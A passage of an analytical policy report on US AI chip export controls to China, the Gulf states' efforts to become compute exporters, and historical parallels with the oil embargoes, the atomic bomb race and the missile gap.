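The Chinese government, on the buyer's side, has restricted the same trade. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and in August 2026 Nvidia told American regulators that China was restricting sales of some H200 products. That month China let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

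Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the entire $2.4 billion had paid for those chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Perhaps the estimate is too high, or many of the chips came through sellers other than Nvidia.

Countries that depend on imported oil rarely refuse it. China's refusal of H200 chips makes sense if its leaders expect another American ban, because every H200 that a Chinese company buys takes a sale from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. The refusal also makes the effect of the American controls harder to judge, since a Chinese laboratory that ran short of chips in 2026 may have been short partly because of its own government.

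China also has supplies to withhold. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025 it put export controls on seven rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and electronics, and widened the controls in October. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says the controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. China produces 99 percent of the world's raw gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony.

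After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China suspended its ban on exporting critical minerals and its latest rare-earth controls. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the ban to 27 January 2027, while the pause on the rare-earth controls runs until 10 January. Other controls remain. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), points out that exporters still need licences and cannot sell to the American military. China threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule but extended the suspension a week later. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to stop the spiral of export controls.

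Minerals are more like oil than chips are, because a magnet maker uses up its rare earths and has to stop production when its stocks run out. This may be why Washington gave way within months in 2025, while Beijing has put up with chip controls for four years.

### Ways around the controls

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, has produced the most detailed estimates of how Chinese companies get their computing power. It estimates that in 2026 rented chips abroad provide 24 percent of that power and smuggled chips 22 percent, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint. Chinese chips and legal imports would make up most of the rest.

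Evidence of smuggling comes from several independent sources. Indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI also found a gap in trade records for 2024 and 2025: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records to trace purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the owners of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips.

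In December 2025 an export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. A US indictment alleges that the company showed the officer dummies bearing stickers peeled from the real servers, which it had sent to China as part of a trade worth at least $510 million. The United States had only eight such officers worldwide in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to senators in December 2026 that smugglers had brought computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

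Renting chips required no deception, because companies believed it was legal. An October 2023 rule banned exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this included renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the bureau now holds that the ban always covered renting. By then Tencent had reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan, and companies had invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, much of it for Chinese customers.

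Losing rented chips would slow China's growth rather than shrink what it has. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives IFP's forecast, made before the new rule, that Chinese companies would go from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million that they rent. If they lost all the rented chips and replaced none, they would have 6 million:

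- with renting, 8.8 ÷ 4.6 = 1.91, or growth of 91 percent
- without renting, 6.0 ÷ 4.6 = 1.30, or growth of 30 percent

Even at 30 percent, China would fall behind quickly, because world production of AI computing power more than triples each year. The calculation may also exaggerate the loss. The rule exempts chips that run commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for TikTok users, and middlemen may offer chips in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Some small data-centre companies may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new customers.

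Stockpiles help some companies much more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips. Smaller laboratories such as Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) lose money and must keep releasing new models to attract investors. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from six months to more than a year.

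Chinese companies can also make do with fewer chips by using better algorithms or distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which gives it some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the work that produced it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted distillation, which it attributed to Zhipu, Moonshot and others. Moonshot says its latest model improved because of a new design. A chip embargo cannot stop distillation, since the Chinese company needs only access to an American model.

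### How many chips China makes

David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites IFP estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, while Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, about 1 to 2 percent as many. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Feith also says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei's latest chip still falls short of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

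Epoch AI expects Huawei's chip output to fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Nvidia's output is growing so fast that this could happen even if Huawei makes more chips than before. Huawei is more optimistic, and says that a new chip for training models will arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But a release date is little evidence of how many chips Huawei can make, and memory is the main obstacle to making more.

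The total compute in China is much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says its estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, and that judgements about whether the controls have worked are therefore based on hunches. Epoch AI's count of chips implies that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, while a widely quoted estimate is 16 times.

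### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between the best models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as the best American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the gap at six to nine months. Chinese companies claim a little less. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, the head of Zhipu replied that it would not take that long.

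The gap in test scores between American and Chinese models narrowed sharply while the controls were in force. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reports that between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 31.6 to 3.7 points on HumanEval, a test of programming. But these tests are rather easy, and when the best models answer nearly every question, their scores are close even if one is much more capable. Harder tasks separate them better. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best.

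American companies have a clearer lead in users. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week.

If compute alone determined how good a model is, China would be much further behind. Assuming American compute triples every year, a country with one-sixteenth as much would be about two and a half years behind (3^2.5 ≈ 16), and one with one-seventh as much would be almost two years behind. The observed gap is about six months, or 20 to 28 percent of those lags. Much of the difference is probably due to distillation, efficient algorithms, published research and the use of most American chips for work other than training frontier models. An embargo on compute therefore delays a rival by less than the difference in chips suggests.

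The delay may also matter less in the areas China cares about most. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers concentrate on efficient models, adoption and using AI in the physical world. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, makes the same point about factories. Models that companies can download and adapt need relatively little compute to run, and using them produces industrial data that can improve the next generation of models. Even a successful embargo on training chips may not prevent this use and the improvements that follow from it.

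### What DeepSeek did and did not show

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a competitor to OpenAI's o1, and many people concluded that the export controls had failed. R1 reportedly cost $6 million to train, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

The $6 million came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model on which it built R1. The paper multiplies the time that the chips ran for by an assumed rent:

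2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

This figure covers V3's final training run. It leaves out salaries, earlier experiments, the extra training that turned V3 into R1, and the cost of owning a cluster of chips. It is a reasonable measure of DeepSeek's efficiency, but people wrongly compared it with American laboratories' entire budgets.

DeepSeek showed that a skilled team with about 2,000 good chips could come close to the frontier. But it trained V3 on American chips, Nvidia's H800s, so its success does not show that China could manage without them. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit the 2022 limits and could sell it legally until October 2023. V3 is therefore evidence that the first version of the controls was too weak, not that stricter controls would fail. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather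 than money.

Later Chinese models may also have depended on American chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. If that is correct, the models' success is evidence of poor enforcement rather than evidence that China no longer needs the chips.

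### Did the controls preserve a lead or create a competitor?

Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, argues that the 2022 decision now looks prescient. Over the following four years, American companies filled data centres with chips that their Chinese rivals could not freely buy, and he considers this privileged access an important reason for the American companies' lead. Comments from Chinese executives give his argument some support. Tencent's president said the November rule would slow the training of its models, and Alibaba's chief executive expects his company's shortage of computing power to worsen over the next two years. These complaints may be partly meant to influence Washington, but executives also have a reason not to exaggerate a shortage, because admitting to one discourages their own investors.

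Huang argues the opposite, that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition makes them stronger, while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but his argument does not depend on his motives. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's, so a ban gives Huawei customers, income and practice. This is Ding and Dafoe's conflict between dependency and the cumulative logic, and James reports that domestic chips have already taken over much of the Chinese market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that sales would instead boost China's chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so he has a commercial interest too.

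Choosing between these accounts requires knowing how China would have done without the controls, which nobody can observe. Comparing China before and after the controls reveals little about their effect, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first ones in 2022 and changed the demand for chips everywhere. China had also been seeking self-sufficiency since long before the controls. It set up a large state fund for semiconductors in 2014, and American sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 gave it further reason to hurry.

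When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, many Chinese companies wanted to buy it, but their government held them back. This suggests that American bans are not the only reason China pursues self-sufficiency, and that selling chips does not reliably create the dependence Huang describes, at least not any more. He could reply that earlier bans taught Beijing to avoid that dependence, and that the United States would still have the customers if it had never stopped selling.

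The two accounts are also compatible, since the controls can leave China with fewer chips throughout the 2020s and a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Which effect matters more depends on whether a few years' lead in AI produces a lasting advantage. People who expect AI systems to start improving themselves soon have reason to accept a stronger Huawei later in exchange for a lead now. Those who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, should worry more about the lost market.

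The November rule may provide better evidence than the previous four years did. If chips are the main constraint, the gap should grow well beyond six months during 2027, and small laboratories without stockpiles should fall further behind than Alibaba or ByteDance. But American companies are also trying to stop distillation, which could slow the same laboratories. Chan, as quoted by Lin, expects blocked distillation to affect minor updates first and the loss of rented chips to affect the large training runs behind new flagship models, so delays to flagships would be the better sign that the rule is working. The government may not keep the rule long enough for its effects to become clear. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a middle path between bargaining with China and robust enforcement as more likely than either.

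### The oil embargoes of 1941 and 1973

The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined in, so Japan lost nearly all its oil imports, about 80 percent of which came from the United States. It had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders could give up their conquests in China or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies while their ships still had fuel. They chose the oilfields, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

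The embargo denied Japan oil but failed to change its policy peacefully. Japan's reserves shrank every day, so its leaders faced a deadline to act. China faces no such deadline since the chips it already has keep working, which makes a desperate response less likely. Seizing TSMC's factories would not solve China's problem either, because they need machines, parts and software from countries that would probably stop supplying them. Some danger remains, though, because a government that expects to fall steadily further behind may prefer a confrontation now to one later.

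In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands because both supported Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. Oil companies responded by sending Arab oil to other customers and other countries' oil to the two embargoed countries. This spread the shortage across all importers, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled by January 1974. Similarly, after 2023, customers in China got computing power despite chip export controls by renting Nvidia processors located in Malaysia.

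Roy Licklider, a political scientist, studied the embargo's effects on the Netherlands, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States in *The Power of Oil* (1988). He found that it had very little effect on their policies towards the Arab–Israeli conflict. Some governments, most noticeably Japan's, changed their public statements but did little of substance that they would not have done anyway. The producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, while Israel still held most of the land it had captured in 1967.

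Licklider's finding is about coercion, the use of a shortage to make another government change its policy. The chip controls have mostly aimed at denial, so they succeed if China has less computing power, even if it never changes its policies. His finding is more discouraging for the bargaining of 2025 and 2026, when chips became part of wider trade negotiations.

The Arab producers also suffered later. Importing countries built emergency reserves, drilled in Alaska and the North Sea, and burned less oil, and in 1986 its price collapsed. That took more than a decade, although the drilling technology was already available. China has to develop much of the technology it lacks, including a replacement for ASML's best machines, which took ASML and its suppliers about two decades to bring to market.

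## The Gulf states: buying computing power with oil money

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates took part in the oil embargo of 1973. They now spend part of their oil income on data centres and hope to sell computing power abroad the way they sell oil. They have cheap energy, huge state funds and governments that can approve building sites quickly. But they do not make AI chips, so they have to buy them from American companies with the US government's permission.

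### The Abu Dhabi campus

Data-centre companies measure the size of their sites in electrical power. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the Emirates announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The Emirates' only nuclear plant supplies roughly that share today.

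G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, leads the project. So far it has started on only the first gigawatt, a cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. In October 2025 G42 expected to complete 200 MW in 2026 and had no confirmed dates for the rest, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* reports that the contractor had put up the building structures by February 2026. By October the 200 MW, which is 4 percent of the planned campus, were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

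The cost is less clear. The Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in January that the 5 GW campus would cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters) gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. The Reuters figure is more plausible if it includes chips. At that rate, the whole campus would cost several times what the minister implied.

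American companies will probably own much of the computing power in the Emirates. Press reports in May 2025 said that a preliminary deal would let the country import 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the Stargate cluster. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, which would also make the country a large customer.

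### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia set up its AI company, Humain, in May 2025 with the crown prince as chairman. The state's Public Investment Fund owns 51 percent. On 1 November 2026 the oil company Saudi Aramco took the other 49 percent, according to the Arab News article *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

Humain already has some working capacity. The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that systems with chips from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, were running by the end of August. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) adds that Humain's Nvidia-based cloud was serving Saudi ministries and businesses. Adobe, Humain's first global software customer, is moving only its regional data-captioning work to Humain's computers.

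The company wants far more capacity, with 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that it agreed with Nvidia in October on up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips. An unnamed American client would use 50 MW of this, though that part still needs a final agreement. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Nebius, a cloud company, signed a preliminary deal for up to 50 MW of the 100 MW under construction at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast, a site that another firm, DataVolt, will own and operate. Even if the two projects do not overlap, they total at most 184 MW, about a ninth of the target for 2027.

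Humain says it will sign up customers before it builds and use their contracts to attract lenders. So far the money has come mainly from the Saudi state. In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to provide up to 1.1 billion riyals, about $293 million, towards chips for roughly 25 MW of computing capacity. At that rate, financing 1.7 GW would take about $20 billion for chips alone.

### What Washington asked for in return

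According to Reuters, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's best processors to G42, and the same amount to Humain. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

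The department relaxed the terms for the Emirates in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced chips without a licence, as well as eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right only until 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. Other state-owned companies need their own approval.

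This reverses what happened with oil. In the 1970s Saudi Arabia gradually bought out Aramco's American owners and took control of the country's main resource. But the Emirates' leading AI company has been told that becoming American is one way to keep its supplies.

Saudi Arabia did not get this treatment. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the kingdom is outside the favoured group of countries, which includes NATO members. The Emirates is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export-control agreements. The rule cites the Emirates' military ties with the United States and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the rule, citing Sheikh Tahnoun's purchase of 49 percent of a Trump cryptocurrency company and a reported risk that technology would reach China.

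### Can a country become an "AI oil state"?

Leicht argues in *Datacenter Delusions* that most countries will gain little power by building data centres. A government might want computing power to run a few sensitive systems at home, run all the AI its economy uses, train specialised models or train frontier models. These aims need different chips and buildings, and training frontier models also takes scarce talent. A country that simply buys chips may achieve none of them. Even a country that runs all its AI at home still imports new chips and models, so it becomes only slightly more independent.

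A country could instead export computing power, as an oil state exports oil. Leicht sees four possible gains:

- It could earn money from renting out chips.
- It could restrict supply to raise prices or put pressure on customers.
- It could threaten to switch sides in a crisis between the United States and China, taking its chips with it.
- It could sell to rich countries that had neglected AI and suddenly needed computing power, much as Qatar gained influence in Germany when Russian gas stopped flowing.

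Restricting supply works only if the exporter is large enough for customers to notice the loss. Leicht's rough benchmark is a major oil power in the 2010s, which had about 5 percent of world production. An AI exporter might need more because it has no equivalent of OPEC, the oil producers' group, to coordinate cuts, or less because nobody can stockpile AI's output. Leicht expected the EU's planned giant data centres and France's projects to reach a combined share of perhaps 2 percent. Smaller hosts would have to rent out chips in a volatile market against competitors with cheaper electricity.

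Any lead is also temporary, because chips break and become outdated, and the exporter depends on its supplier for new ones. Leicht thinks the lasting advantage would be the ability to run chips cheaply and at scale when other countries lack the electricity or the political support. He expects the Emirates to manage this and thinks Saudi Arabia might. He estimated that in the best case the Emirates would have the equivalent of about 2 million H100 chips by the end of 2026, on a path to perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the world's computing power.

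The first 200 MW fall far short of that. Humain expects to fit about 6,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips into 14 MW. At that density, 200 MW would hold about 86,000. If each does the work of 2.5 H100s, they would equal 215,000 H100s, about a tenth of Leicht's best case. Estimates of China's computing power and its share of the world total imply about 37 million H100 equivalents worldwide, so the first phase would be about 0.6 percent of the total. The Emirates has other data centres, but it probably still has far too little computing power for withholding it to hurt anyone much.

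### The case for Gulf leverage

The Gulf states can arguably have influence before they have much computing power, because AI companies need resources these states already own, such as energy. Rod Solaimani, who manages OpenAI's partnerships in the region, told the Emirati state news agency WAM that talks with the Emirates began in 2023 with the question of whether there would be enough chips and energy (*UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026). He was praising a partner in its own official media, but the energy argument is sound if American companies cannot connect new data centres to the grid fast enough.

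Capital also gives the Gulf states leverage. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A large investor can ask for data centres and access to models in return. The Gulf also lies between Europe, Asia and Africa, and G42 wants to link all three through a network of AI hubs. The Emirates has developed its own models, such as Jais, and Al Olama says the country wants to help others with sovereign AI.

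The July rule supports this reply, since the Emirates gained easier access to chips before the campus opened. But investment and help against Iran are older forms of influence, and the Emirates could have offered both without building data centres. Saudi Arabia also has oil wealth and remains outside the favoured group, so money alone does not seem enough. The energy argument was also weaker in 2026 than it may be later, because factories could not make enough chips. When chips are the scarcest input, their supplier has a stronger bargaining position than a country with spare electricity.

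### Comparing the two kinds of income

Oil has made the Gulf states rich because it sells for far more than it costs to extract. Saudi Aramco spends roughly $3 to $4 to pump a barrel. If wells and equipment add another $10 or so, the total cost is about $14. At an assumed price of $70, that leaves a margin of about $56.

A data-centre owner's costs are mostly chips. Suppose a Blackwell chip costs $50,000 with its share of the server and network, and the owner replaces it after five years. The cost per chip each year is then approximately:

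- $10,000 for the chip
- $1,200 for the building and power equipment, at $10 million per MW over 20 years
- $1,000 for electricity, at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour
- $1,800 for staff, repairs and other costs

The total is $14,000. These are assumptions rather than either company's accounts, but they imply a construction cost of about $31 billion per gigawatt, close to Reuters' figure for Stargate UAE. If customers rent the chip 90 percent of the time, they pay for 7,884 hours a year:

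margin = (hourly rent × 7,884) − $14,000

| | Income | Cost | Margin | Margin as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrel of oil at $70 | $70 | $14 | $56 | 80% |
| Barrel of oil at $35 | $35 | $14 | $21 | 60% |
| Chip for a year at $10 an hour | $78,800 | $14,000 | $64,800 | 82% |
| Chip for a year at $3 an hour | $23,700 | $14,000 | $9,700 | 41% |
| Chip for a year at $1.50 an hour | $11,800 | $14,000 | –$2,200 | Loss |

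None of these margins includes interest or the return that investors expect.

Computing power is as profitable as oil when it rents for $10 an hour, which is close to SpaceX's reduced price for short rentals. Large customers usually pay less, however, and the shortage that raised rents may end before the Gulf's biggest projects open. Saudi Arabia would still make money on every barrel if the price of oil halved from $70, but a data-centre owner would lose money if the rent halved from $3 an hour.

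Even free electricity would reduce the total cost of computing power by only about 7 percent, whereas about 70 percent goes on equipment, mostly bought abroad. The Gulf's main energy advantage is therefore that it can supply a lot of power soon. A host country can also let its tenants own the chips, as the Emirates largely seems to be doing. It then avoids the cost of replacing them but earns only rent and income from selling electricity.

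If Humain reached its target of 3 GW, it would have about 1.3 million Blackwell chips. Rented out at $3 an hour each, they would earn about $12 billion a year after costs. Saudi Arabia normally exports around 6 million barrels of oil a day, which earn about $120 billion a year at a margin of $56 a barrel. Computing power would earn about a tenth as much as oil. At $10 an hour it would earn about two-thirds as much, but only if the shortage lasted until Humain had built all 3 GW.

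### What the war with Iran changed

The Emirates' alliance with the United States gave it access to chips but also made its data centres a target. The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that hosted American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video, which included a map said to show the site. People familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

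Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the Emirates was reconsidering the design. Four of them said it would probably replace the single campus with data centres spread across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, but acknowledged that it continually reviewed the details. Both accounts may be true, because the sources expected the first phase to continue with some modifications. A dispersed network would be harder to destroy but would probably cost more, and it would be better suited to running models for users than to training one very large model.

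Construction continued during the war. An executive at Khazna, the G42 company building the campus, said there had been no delivery delays because Khazna had already moved the equipment to the site. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's existing data centres stayed open throughout. He was trying to reassure customers, but the nearly finished buildings support his account of the construction.

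The closures of the Strait of Hormuz were less directly connected to these plans. Most Gulf oil leaves by tanker through the strait, but a data centre sends its output through cables, so a finished one could keep earning money during a closure. But the Gulf states pay for chips with oil revenue, so a long closure would leave them less to spend. The design changes that Reuters describes are meant to protect against missiles and drones, not a blockade.

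The war has also made it harder to attract investors. On 10 October the Houthis, a Yemeni group allied with Iran, attacked Riyadh's airport and killed at least 13 people. Saudi Arabia then postponed its main investment conference until 2027. Humain's chief executive had been due to speak there, at a time when the company was trying to rely less on its shareholders' money. Daniel Benaim, a former American official, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for countries that had marketed themselves as safe havens.

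### How far the Gulf case applies elsewhere

Few countries have the Gulf's combination of cheap energy, large state funds and quick construction approvals. If even the Emirates gains little leverage from its data centres, countries with expensive power and tight budgets should expect to gain even less. Success in the Gulf would be much weaker evidence about their prospects, because they could not copy the conditions behind it. Britain or Japan may also want data centres for other reasons, such as protecting sensitive records, and the Gulf's export income is a poor measure of how well data centres serve those purposes.

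The evidence of dependence on the chip supplier extends beyond the Emirates. The November chip rule covers the Emirates too, except for shipments to approved buyers, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. In Malaysia, which lacks the Emirates' investments and military ties, the rule exempts only certain companies linked to the United States, and Nvidia halted deliveries within days. Whether G42 keeps its exemption after 6 April 2027 will give a better idea of how much the Emirates' investments and military ties protect it.

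## Earlier technology races: the bomb, the missile gap and Japan

At least three times since 1939, Americans have feared that a rival would beat them to a decisive technology. They feared that Nazi Germany would build the first atomic bomb, that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in bombers and missiles, and that Japan would take over the industries of the future. They were wrong about Germany and the Soviet Union, and mostly wrong about Japan. These episodes show how such fears arise and whether governments slow down when the facts change.

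### The German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938. Leading physicists quickly realised that this could lead to an enormously powerful weapon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*. Several of those who urged the American government to act, including Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, had fled fascism in Europe. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* says the Americans went on fearing a German bomb because Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel Prize winner, had stayed to work for the Nazis.

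Germany, however, was hardly racing. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl write in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments chief and physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers. The Nuclear Museum dates the decision to the end of 1942. Either way, Germany gave up at about the time the United States began in earnest, with the US Army setting up the Manhattan Project in August 1942. By 1944 the project was taking up 0.4 percent of American GDP.

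It took the Americans about two years to learn the truth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team of soldiers and scientists called the Alsos Mission into Europe behind the advancing Allied armies. In November 1944 the team found German research papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific leader, later called these "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. A cautious person could still imagine a hidden project, since the Allies had not yet occupied most of Germany, but by the spring of 1945 the Allies had seen enough of the country to rule that out.

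The first American bomb test was eight months after Strasbourg. Work continued partly because Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. Officials also had to justify spending about $2 billion. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. The Soviet Union was also replacing Germany as the rival. Shortly after the fighting ended, the Alsos team entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due to occupy it and took away a considerable part of the world's radium without telling the Soviets.

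The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, when he heard that Germany had no bomb. Hardly any of his colleagues followed. He later wrote that most of those he asked wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Fear of a German bomb had helped start the project, but these other motives were enough to keep scientists working on it after that fear was gone.

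Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. They argue that better intelligence could have freed resources for the rest of the war effort and delayed nuclear weapons. This is probably right, but the intelligence would have had to be very reliable, because wrongly dismissing the German program could have left Hitler with the only atomic bombs in the world. Even a small chance that a rival is serious can justify racing when losing would be that bad.

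Winning the race gave the United States a four-year nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested its own bomb in August 1949. Belfield and Ruhl point out that the Soviets could not have stolen the secrets so early if the Americans had not raced to discover them. Hatz describes a study in which the philosopher Toby Ord infers from this spying that even an AI laboratory as secretive as Los Alamos would leak its main ideas, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have little time for safety work.

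The Americans also tried to use their lead to set rules for everyone. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to another study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This counts against the idea that one country should win the AI race first and negotiate afterwards, though one failure at the start of the Cold War doesn't prove that a leader can never negotiate from strength.

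### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Belief in a bomber gap owed a good deal to Soviet showmanship. At an air display near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviet air force is said to have flown the same few long-range bombers past foreign observers more than once. American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred of these bombers by about 1960, but it had fewer than 200 by then. In the meantime, Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for, and the United States later built 744 B-52 bombers. American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956 and found few of the new bombers, but Eisenhower could not say so publicly without revealing the flights.

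Fear of a missile gap followed the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. In 1958, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles in the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Some American experts believed that the Soviets could soon blackmail the world or destroy American forces in a surprise attack.

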